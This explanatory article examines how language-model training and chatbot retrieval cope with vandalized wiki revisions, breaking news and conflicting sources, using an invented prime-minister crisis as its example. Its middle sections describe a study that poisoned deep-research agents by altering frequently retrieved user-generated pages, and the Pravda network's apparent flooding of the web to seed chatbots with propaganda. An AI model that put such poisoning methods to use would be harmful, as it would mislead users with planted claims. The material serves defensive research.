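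Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the classifications were provably safe from attacks lasting up to six to nine months, and accuracy fell only slightly from 54%.

Such a defence can easily handle a false wiki edit that lasts 21 minutes, since the edit could affect only one month's model. A hoax that stays up for years is harder to handle, because if the builder trains each month's model on a full dump, every model sees the hoax and voting won't remove it. To prevent this, the builder would have to find out when each sentence was first added, and train each month's model only on text added that month.

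Voting also works against recent facts. If a prime minister resigned last week, 23 of the 24 models would have learned that this person was still in office, and they would outvote the one that was right. The headline test hints at this problem. Accuracy on world news was 59% for a model trained on only the latest month and 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months together.

The experiment trained a small classifier for each month on top of a shared language model, which took little compute. Training 24 large language models from scratch would take far too much, and it isn't obvious how to combine their outputs by vote when the output is a paragraph of free text. For now, it is more practical to use timestamps when selecting the data. A builder can require a claim to survive for some time before including it in the training data.

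## Can training teach a model which sources and dates to trust?

Dataset builders who use a page's history to choose a revision usually then discard the history, so the model gets only the text. In ordinary pretraining, the developer joins documents into one long stream, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Prediction errors count the same on every token, regardless of who wrote the text or when. If a corpus contained both revision 504 of the invented crisis page, which falsely reported an arrest, and revision 505, which corrected it, the two would have equal weight and nothing would mark 505 as the correction.

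A model can partly make up for a missing label by guessing the source from the style. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

Here x is the next token, c is the text so far, f is a possible source, and Σ sums over all sources. Suppose a passage seems 90% likely to come from Wikipedia and 10% from Reddit, and that the next word is "resigned" 60% of the time on Wikipedia and 20% of the time on Reddit. The model should give "resigned" a probability of 56% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2). If a label names Wikipedia as the source, the probability should be 60%.

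A model can use style to tell an encyclopedia from a forum, but not revision 504 from revision 505, because the false sentence is written in the same sober prose as the rest. When two versions contradict each other and nothing else distinguishes them, the model tends to prefer the more frequent one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training small models on maths problems, some solved correctly and others by a consistent but false system. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models preferred the false one in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, they preferred it in 90%.

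### Putting the web address before the text

The web address is the easiest label to add, since crawls already record it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. The model could use the address to predict the text, but it was not trained to predict the address itself. The researchers left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% across ten standard tests when used without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

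With the unlabelled final stage, the labelled model's average rose to 56.7%. It had trained on 160 billion tokens and matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The method added almost no computation. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

These tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model doubts claims from poor sources. Trust seems to have had little to do with the gain, because the average was still 56.7% when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string. The model benefited from knowing which documents belonged together, even when the label had no meaning.

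An address in the prompt can also change how a trained model answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with that of the forum 4chan. This shows that the model had learned to associate addresses with kinds of text, but not that it had learned less from 4chan's false claims during training.

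Other kinds of label have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did help. But a model given both the address and a fine-grained score performed about as well as one with no labels, so adding more labels doesn't always improve a model.

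Developers already train large models with such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes starting each training document with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The report doesn't list a date or the state of the page among these fields.

Labels can also help trace a claim. Gao and colleagues describe work by Muhammad Khalifa and others, who put an identifier after each document so that a model could learn to name the source document for an answer. If the identifier included the revision number, someone could check whether editors had later reverted that revision.

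### Adding dates

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) added a prefix such as "year: 2018" to news articles. The researchers could then update the model with newer articles in a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain it, with similar performance and no loss of older knowledge. Without dates, a model trained only on new articles tends to forget the old ones, because it can't distinguish new facts from old ones.

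A model learns to use a date only when the date helps it predict something. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this with the biographies of 25,000 invented people, whose employers and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Each record began with a phrase such as "In 2010,". Zhao and Zhu measured the value of the year as the amount by which it could reduce the prediction error:

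value of the year = lowest error without the year − lowest error with the year

Suppose half the records about a country name one prime minister and half name the successor. Without the year, a model can do no better than give each name a 50% chance, an error of one bit per record. With the year, the error can fall to zero. But if all the older records come before the newer ones in training, neighbouring records nearly always agree, so the year barely reduces the error at any point in training.

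Models trained on shuffled records used the year and could answer questions about 2005 as well as 2020. Models trained on records in date order mostly retained the facts that came last in training, but they needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact.

Dates therefore work well against outdated statements, because the date explains why they contradict newer ones. They help much less with vandalism. Revisions 504 and 505 were saved on the same afternoon, so a label with the year, or even the day, wouldn't separate them. A label accurate to the minute would, but a later revision isn't necessarily better, since revision 504 was newer than the accurate revision 503.

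Training on data in date order can also help, even without labels. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Common Crawl data from 2018 to 2025 in date order and compared it with a model trained on shuffled data from 2020 to 2024. Both did about equally well on general tests. On multiple-choice questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a team, the shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and was close to guessing on those about 2024. The researchers suspect that older facts had an advantage because successive crawls repeated them.

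The ordered model got 38.6% of the questions about 2024 right, but only 32.4% of those about 2020 (guessing would give about 25%). Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the older knowledge by averaging models from different years and by mixing 2020 data back in at the end. Averaging made the model worse at recent facts and recovered almost no older knowledge. Mixing in 2020 data helped slightly with older facts but made the model worse at newer ones.

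Training in date order would give the last crawl the most influence. That helps if the last crawl captured the repaired page, but does harm if it captured the vandalized one. But even the repaired page doesn't contradict the claim of an arrest.

Some researchers avoid mixing dates by training separate models. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, each trained with about 2,000 GPU-hours. *TiMoE* (2025) trains one model per period and answers a question about a given date by combining only the models whose data goes no later than that date. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between such models and ordinary ones shrinks as the models grow, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. A strict cutoff prevents a model from learning about later events, but it doesn't remove false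 text that was already online.

### Repeating trusted text and removing doubtful text

Developers can include a trusted source several times in the training data without labeling it, as those of GPT-3 and OLMo 2 did with Wikipedia. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a roughly linear relationship between how often a fact occurred in the training data and how likely the model was to recall it correctly. Repeating a source requires extra training, which came to about 11 billion tokens in one OLMo 2 training mix.

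Repeating a source can turn its mistake into the majority version. Suppose a corpus has three crawled copies of an earthquake article that correctly give 40 deaths, and one copy from a dump in which a vandal has changed the number to 400. A quarter of the copies are wrong. If the builder uses the dump four times, four of the seven copies are wrong, or 57%. That is close to the 60% at which the small maths models preferred the false solution in most pairs.

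Filtering removes doubtful text by dropping whole documents. When Gao and colleagues used a classifier to keep the best 70% of documents, the average score rose from 55.7% to 56.0%, less than the gain from adding addresses. The comparison is a little unfair to filtering, because the same classifier had already filtered that corpus. Filtering also takes more compute, since the classifier has to read every document. A filter that judges whole websites doesn't help with wiki text, because it can only keep or drop all of Wikipedia. Removing revision 504 requires the page's history.

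### Do models learn which sources are reliable?

None of these experiments shows whether a model comes to believe one source more than another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this directly in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. Other training examples were definitions linking an alias to a person, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source labels. Definitions with label A always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with label B never did. For example, a B definition might link an alias to Socrates when the answers about that alias described someone else.

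In the second stage, the model saw new definitions, some with label A and some with the other label, but no questions or answers about the new aliases. All these definitions were correct, and only the label could hint at their reliability. The researchers then asked about the new people without including a label. The model answered better when the definition had come with label A, so it had learned more from the source that had been consistent before, although nobody had programmed it to.

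The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. The researchers also found it in other model families. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests this happens because the model infers from the earlier examples that a source is reliable and then learns from it accordingly.

Several results make it hard to say how far this extends to real training data. The effect appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition. When the model had to name the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The effect also weakened as the batches got larger (a batch is the set of examples a model processes before each adjustment). Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens but are still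 a tiny part of the data, so it isn't clear whether the effect would be weak there too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their datasets as toys and leave tests on real training data to future work.

They also warn that claims can be consistent and still be false. A model might learn to trust a conspiracy theory because many pages agree with it. Republished copies of a wiki page could mislead a model in the same way, by making Wikipedia's mistakes look confirmed.

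### When the trusted source is wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested imperfect labels, which are closer to Wikipedia's situation. When 95% of the definitions with label A were true and 95% of those with label B were false, the model relied more on the label than on whether a definition agreed with the rest of the data. It absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source.

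The main weakness of source labels for wiki text is that a vandalized revision carries the same label as a sound one. Most of Wikipedia is sound, so a model that learns to trust the label "Wikipedia" would also trust revision 504. The label could make the false claim of an arrest more convincing than it would be without a label.

A label that also records what happened to the text could separate the two cases. Suppose 10,000 new statements have the Wikipedia label and 100 of them are false. Editors remove 200 statements within a day, and 80 of those are false. With only the source label, every statement has a 1% chance of being false. If the label also records the removals, the chance is 40% for the removed statements and 0.2% for the rest. (The numbers are invented, and the gap would be much smaller on a disputed page, where editors remove many true statements.)

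But a model may not use such a warning as intended. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a warning not to use it. The models still produced insecure code in 76.7% of tests, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of models trained without the warning. All of their outputs also reproduced the warning. Similarly, in *Believe It or Not*, putting a disclaimer at the top of every false document barely reduced the model's belief in plausible falsehoods, although it did reduce belief in absurd ones.

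The results probably differ from those of the alias experiment because the aliases came with thousands of answers that showed which label to distrust. A warning alone gives the model little reason to treat the text differently, because it is still trained to predict the words that follow. A model would therefore probably need many reverted revisions alongside text that contradicts them before a "reverted" label had much effect. A builder would have to deliberately add vandalism to the training data, and the model still might not learn to distrust it.

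If the builder already knows that editors reverted a revision, leaving it out is simpler and safer than labeling it. Labels make more sense for text whose reliability is still uncertain, such as a revision saved ten minutes before the copy was made, or a page in the middle of an edit war. Removing all such text would leave the dataset with very little about recent events.

### A header that records the revision's condition

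For revision 504, a header with the source, time and stability might look like this:

```
Source: en.wikipedia.org
Revision saved: 2026-03-04 15:31 UTC
Stability: reverted after 21 minutes
```

The last line for revision 505 would be "not reverted within 24 hours". For revision 507, which was ten minutes old when the builder copied the page on Thursday, it would be "too new to judge". A program could fill in all three lines from the page's history. A header of about 40 tokens would add 4% to the length of a 1,000-token article.

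Nobody appears to have tested a header like this. The nearest example is *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026), which began each document with a line such as "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". But its "stability" label describes how long facts of that kind normally stay valid, so mathematics is "evergreen" and share prices are "ephemeral". Revisions 504 and 505 would almost certainly get the same label, since both report the same news.

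Li and colleagues took the 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues had trained with web addresses and trained it on another 8 billion tokens. Its average score on ten tests rose from 52.4% to 53.5%, while the same amount of ordinary training lowered it to 51.6%. The training took 192 GPU-hours, not counting the time a second language model spent reading and labeling every document. The labeling model agreed with larger commercial models on 75.5% of the stability labels, the lowest rate among the three fields.

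Without the stability field, the average score fell by only 0.16 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The wording of the prompt's header mattered more. The full model scored 40.4% on TruthfulQA with a header describing an official FAQ and 34.8% with one describing a personal opinion on X. The two headers differed in source, content and stability, so it is unclear which field caused the gap.

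The design of *MAPLE* (2026) would suit a test of revision headers. It trains otherwise identical models on news articles with and without labels for the address, country and continent, then questions them with and without the labels. This separates the effect of training on the labels from the effect of seeing them in the prompt.

A revision header would still have two practical problems. First, it describes the whole page, while the false claim about an arrest is one sentence in an otherwise accurate article, so "reverted" would cast doubt on the true sentences too. Marking individual sentences would be more precise but would take more work and tokens. Second, a header can be forged, since anyone can type "not reverted within 24 hours" at the top of a web page. A builder can remove fake headers from the training data, but prompts to the finished model may still contain them. *Steerable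 by Design* avoids this by feeding its labels to the model through a separate channel that can't be changed by ordinary text.

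## How should a model weigh sources while a political story is still changing?

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false sentence can reach readers without entering a training set. On the invented crisis page, the false claim that police had arrested the prime minister was up from 15:31 to 15:52, so a chatbot that opened the page at 15:40 could have repeated it seconds later. A dataset builder can wait a day to see whether anyone reverts an edit, but someone who asks about a resignation the afternoon it happens wants an answer sooner than that.

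As with Siri in 2018, the damage would end once the chatbot retrieved the repaired page. If 1,000 people asked about the prime minister, spread evenly over the day, about 15 would ask while the false claim was up. The number would probably be higher because people ask more questions when news breaks, which is also when vandals arrive.

Search engines complicate this, because a chatbot often gets an engine's stored copy of a page, or only a short extract from it. The engine may never copy the bad revision, or it may keep showing that revision after editors have repaired the page.

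A chatbot can partly make up for the missing waiting period by checking a wiki page's history. At 15:40, the history would show that someone had added the arrest nine minutes earlier. The claim could still be true, since true news also appears within minutes, but such a recent edit is a good reason to look for another source. Wikimedia's breaking-news flag could prompt the same check for new articles.

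### More searches, same pages

Deep-research agents are programs that run many searches and combine the results into a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many of them may not protect against one bad page.

In one test, three open-source agents each worked through 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites where the public can post or edit, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same page from one of these sites for more than one question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a product-comparison topic.

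The researchers then took a frequently retrieved page and added a short recommendation for something that doesn't exist. They changed only the text the agents received, not the real website. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports included the invented recommendation.

The risk for political news could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues mostly studied consumer questions, such as how to cancel an internet contract. Most of the editable pages came from Reddit, and less than a tenth came from Wikipedia and four other sites combined. But their paper also cites research in which about 30% of the citations in chatbots' answers to political questions came from user-generated pages.

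Blocking all sites with user-generated pages stopped the attack and barely changed the reports' quality scores, though the researchers warn that these scores aren't very sensitive to the choice of sources. For a news event, blocking Wikipedia would also remove a page where many people collect and correct reports. Commercial products already differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's deep-research product and 0.4% in OpenAI's.

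### Four rules for conflicting sources

The table applies four possible rules to the invented crisis. The true answers are no on Wednesday and yes on Thursday.

| Rule | Wednesday 15:40: have police arrested the prime minister? | Thursday 17:20: has parliament accepted the resignation? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest report | Yes | Yes |
| Trust the most settled source | No | Not yet |
| Count agreement | Yes, if other sites have copied the claim | Not yet, because most pages date from before the vote |
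| Date the claim and state the uncertainty | Someone added this to Wikipedia at 15:31, and no news outlet has confirmed it | Yes, according to an update at 17:10 |

The newest report is usually best when an event has a clear before and after, such as a resignation or a vote. It is less reliable in the first hours of a confusing event. On the day of the Newtown shooting in 2012, news organizations named the gunman's brother as the killer, so an earlier report that gave no name would have been more accurate.

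Settled sources are best for background that the news doesn't change, such as how a parliament accepts a resignation. They go out of date when events change, and an old text can also be false. Zhang and colleagues mention the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that one editor wrote on Chinese Wikipedia. No one discovered them for over a decade, until 2022.

Agreement between reporters is strong evidence when they have separate sources. For example, one may have seen the prime minister's letter while another spoke to someone at the cabinet meeting. Even reputable outlets can agree and be wrong when they rely on the same source. After the Newtown shooting, many outlets named the gunman's brother as the shooter because an official had mixed up the brothers' names.

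Attaching a date to each claim often resolves the conflict between them. "Parliament will vote on Thursday" and "parliament has accepted the resignation" were both true when they were written. Stating uncertainty works less well when little is uncertain, as when someone asks who won an election held a year ago. Saying that "reports conflict" can also make a fabricated claim look credible, because it suggests that each side has some evidence.

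A model should probably check the sources' dates first, since this takes little effort and shows which of the four states of a news page may be involved. If the sources still disagree, the model should compare how many independent origins each claim has and how reliable those origins have been. It should then express only the uncertainty that remains.

### Two reports or one?

Two reports count as independent evidence only if the second didn't come from the first. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

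odds after = odds before × strength of report 1 × strength of report 2

A report's strength is how many times more likely the report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) and each report has a strength of 4.

- If the reports are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1. The probability is 80%.
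- If one copied the other, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, or 1 to 1. The probability is 50%.

The copy has a strength of 1 because the second site would have published the claim whether or not it was true. Ten copies of one report still leave the probability at 50%, but a model that treated them as ten independent reports would put it above 99.999%.

Often nobody knows whether one site copied another. Suppose an independent report would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, and there is an even chance that the second site copied the first. The second report would then appear 90% of the time if the claim were true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% if it were false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its strength is 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%), and the final probability is 60%.

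Suppose a local news site copies the false report of an arrest from the invented page at 15:36, and a chatbot repeats it at 15:40. All three have the same origin, but someone who sees them might think three sources agree. An editor could then cite the news site on Wikipedia, and the claim would appear to have a source.

In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economy minister, someone added a false "Wilhelm" to his many first names on German Wikipedia. Newspapers printed the name, and when Wikipedia editors questioned it, others cited a Spiegel Online article as proof.

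Identical wording, shared mistakes and the lack of a named source all suggest that one source copied another. A wiki's edit history helps show which came first, because it records the minute each sentence was added. If a sentence was added to the wiki at 15:31 and the matching news story appeared at 15:36, the news site may have copied the wiki. If the story appeared at 15:20, the wiki editor probably copied the news site. Either way, the two count as one source. A chatbot's answer doesn't count as another source, because it is based only on sources the chatbot found or was trained on.

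Whether sources are independent also depends on the claim. Two reporters who quote the same police spokesperson are two sources for what the spokesperson said, but only one for whether police arrested anyone.

### How chatbots handle conflicting sources

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) is an early test of how models choose between web pages. It used 238 questions with conflicting answers online and 2,208 paragraphs from web pages. The models mostly favoured text closely relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

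The models in that test are now old, but the preference would be risky with breaking news. A false sentence about an arrest directly answers "Has the prime minister been arrested?" An accurate article about the resignation may not mention an arrest, so it would seem less relevant.

Models may also fail to lower their confidence when evidence conflicts. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence tended to reduce models' confidence, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

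One proposed remedy is credibility-aware generation, which Ruotong Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility and trained models to use the labels. The models then performed better when given misleading documents. As with source labels in training, a vandalized page on a reliable website could still get a high rating.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest audit of chatbots' news answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% (EBU, 2025). In one case, ChatGPT named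 Francis as the current pope months after he had died.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. The 45% figure includes problems such as poor attribution, so it isn't the share of answers that were false.

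The products in that audit are now well over a year old, and the audit appears to have no direct successor. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. It also cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

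The closest recent test is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the first report in a planned series. The ten-week audit of five models found persistent failures on time-sensitive civic facts, according to *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a Disrupts news summary drafted with AI from the announcement. Repeated testing suits this subject because a single-day audit can miss an error that comes and goes.

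Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can be factually accurate but fail on context and judgement, which can subtly legitimize conspiracy theories.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites in March 2025. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a French government agency's figure of more than 190. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

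The sites republish content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others, and produce none of their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). If all 150 sites carry the same article from a state news agency, they are one source, however many search results they fill.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience was chatbots. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with claims so that language models absorb and repeat them. NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* took this as evidence that the claims had entered the chatbots' training data.

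Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Britain and Switzerland, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The 34 answers that cited the network came from narrow prompts about claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because these subjects were "data voids", where a search finds little reliable information.

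They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring method, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These are good reasons not to treat 33% as the rate an ordinary user would see. The 5% figure isn't that rate either, because it comes from 13 English prompts chosen to test known falsehoods. Gemini's rate was 13.5%, and its answers to the same prompt were the least consistent.

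Neither study can establish whether the network has changed the models. A citation to a Pravda site shows that a chatbot found the page through a search, but it is little evidence of what the model learned in training. Grooming and data voids can also occur together, because someone can fill a void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, but they found little sign of systematic influence. For now, there is better evidence that the network affects searches on obscure subjects than that it reshapes models.

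Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About two thirds of the rest warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". A rule of stating uncertainty can lead to this mistake when a model doesn't first check where each report came from.

*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models on Russian disinformation and found that their answers shifted with the language of the prompt, though not always towards the politics associated with that language.

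Some developers try to remove such material before training. The makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. A blocklist can remove known sites, but not the same claims when they appear elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 documents from search results in nine languages. A method based on lists of propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, and many of these were on mainstream sites that no blocklist includes.

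### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Weighing sources by their records requires someone to judge those records. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of frequently discussed sources, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Editors should normally not cite deprecated sources. The list influences what Wikipedia's articles contain, and therefore what language models learn from them.

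Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, is one of the list's best-known critics. He argues that it excludes many conservative outlets, so articles reflect one side's sources while appearing neutral. In 2025, he proposed abolishing source blacklists, allowing competing articles on the same subject, and returning to Wikipedia's original neutrality policy.

Republican politicians have made similar complaints. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about left-wing bias, objecting that editors rated the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, reliable but blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Two months earlier, Representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace had opened an inquiry into organized attempts to slant articles, including those about Israel.

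The Wikimedia Foundation replies that volunteers, not its staff, decide what articles contain. Editors say they rate sources by their record of checking facts and correcting mistakes, and that a biased source can still be reliable. They rate the Wall Street Journal's news reporting as reliable, though its opinion section is conservative, and have deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. They blacklisted the Heritage Foundation's website for reasons beyond accuracy, after reports that Heritage planned to identify anonymous editors.

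These examples don't settle whether the list is fair overall. Editors may judge an outlet's mistakes more harshly when they dislike its politics, and few of them may share the views of the outlets they reject. But an uneven list doesn't prove bias, because outlets can differ in how often they publish false stories.

Research gives each side some support. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado found that English Wikipedia tended to describe right-leaning public figures somewhat more negatively than left-leaning ones. The difference could come from biased editing, from the sources or from what the people did. In 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When they gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.90).

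That study suggests that people across parties can tell mainstream news from sites that invent stories. It is less helpful for comparing two established outlets with different politics, which is what many of the arguments over Wikipedia's list are about.

A single rating per outlet is too coarse, because the same source can be better evidence for some claims than for others. An opposition newspaper's report that the prime minister has been disgraced is weak evidence, since the newspaper might print that even if it were false. Its report that the opposition lost a vote is much stronger evidence, because it would have little reason to invent that. Naming the source in an answer lets readers who disagree with the model's rating judge the claim themselves.

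### What developers tell their models to do

Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, a model should use evidence from reliable sources on factual questions. On subjects with several viewpoints, it should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention according to its acceptance and its evidence. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when half a country believes a rumour with no evidence behind it.

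A model shouldn't avoid a subject just because it is controversial. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarizing event as a kind of agenda, because refusal implicitly favours the existing account.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets similar aims for Claude models. They should be fair to people across the political spectrum, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions. They should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, while staying accurate on sensitive subjects. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of scientific or government bodies, and considers it dishonest to give vague answers to avoid controversy.

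Both companies therefore separate disputes over values from disputes over facts. A model can present the arguments for and against a prime minister's policies without taking a side. Whether police arrested the prime minister is a question of fact, so giving both versions equal space would be unfair to the reader.

These passages don't specify which sources count as reliable or how to count copied reports. They also describe defaults, which businesses that build on the models can often change. For example, Anthropic lets a debate-practice service turn off balanced perspectives.

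Political pressure may affect how companies apply such rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its work on neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". A company under pressure may correct a real slant, but it may also be tempted to present a settled fact as opinion.

Tests of even-handedness can't rule out that a model repeats false claims. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to measure bias, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. But a chatbot could be even-handed while repeating false arrest rumours about politicians, as long as it did so equally often for both parties.

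### One answer from five sources

Suppose someone asks a chatbot at 15:45 on Wednesday whether police have arrested the prime minister of the invented country. The chatbot finds five sources:

- A news agency reported at 14:00 that the prime minister had offered to resign and that parliament would vote on Thursday.
- The Wikipedia page has included an arrest since 15:31, with no citation.
- An opposition member of parliament posted at 15:33 that police had arrested the prime minister, but gave no details.
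- A local news site published the same sentence as Wikipedia at 15:36, also without a source.
- The national broadcaster quoted a police spokesperson at 15:40, who denied any arrest.

A good answer might be:

> The prime minister has probably not been arrested. As of 15:45 on Wednesday, police deny making an arrest, according to the national broadcaster. An opposition member of parliament says the prime minister has been arrested but has given no details. The prime minister has offered to resign, and parliament is due to vote on Thursday.

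The answer begins with "probably not" because the user asked a factual question and the evidence favours one side. "Reports conflict" would be true but less useful. A flat "no" would rely too heavily on the police, who could be mistaken or have reasons to deny an arrest.

An example with invented numbers shows why the answer leaves out Wikipedia and the local site. Suppose the odds of an arrest start at 1 to 20. The politician's claim only doubles them, because a political opponent might say this even if it weren't true, and the police denial divides them by three. The odds are then 1 to 30, a probability of about 3%. If the chatbot also treated the two web pages as independent reports that each multiply the odds by 4, the probability would rise to about 35%.

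Mentioning those pages would also make the rumour seem more widely reported than it is. But if the user asked about the Wikipedia page, the answer should explain that someone added the claim at 15:31 without a source.

The answer attributes the denial to the police and the claim to an opposition politician, so readers who distrust either can take that into account. It doesn't call the politician's post a lie, because the politician may have believed it. It also avoids loaded phrases such as "in disgrace".

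"Due to vote" is safer than "will vote", because parliament could change its plans. Including the time matters most if someone saves or shares the answer. If the user asks again at 18:00, the chatbot should search again, since police could have made an arrest after 15:45.
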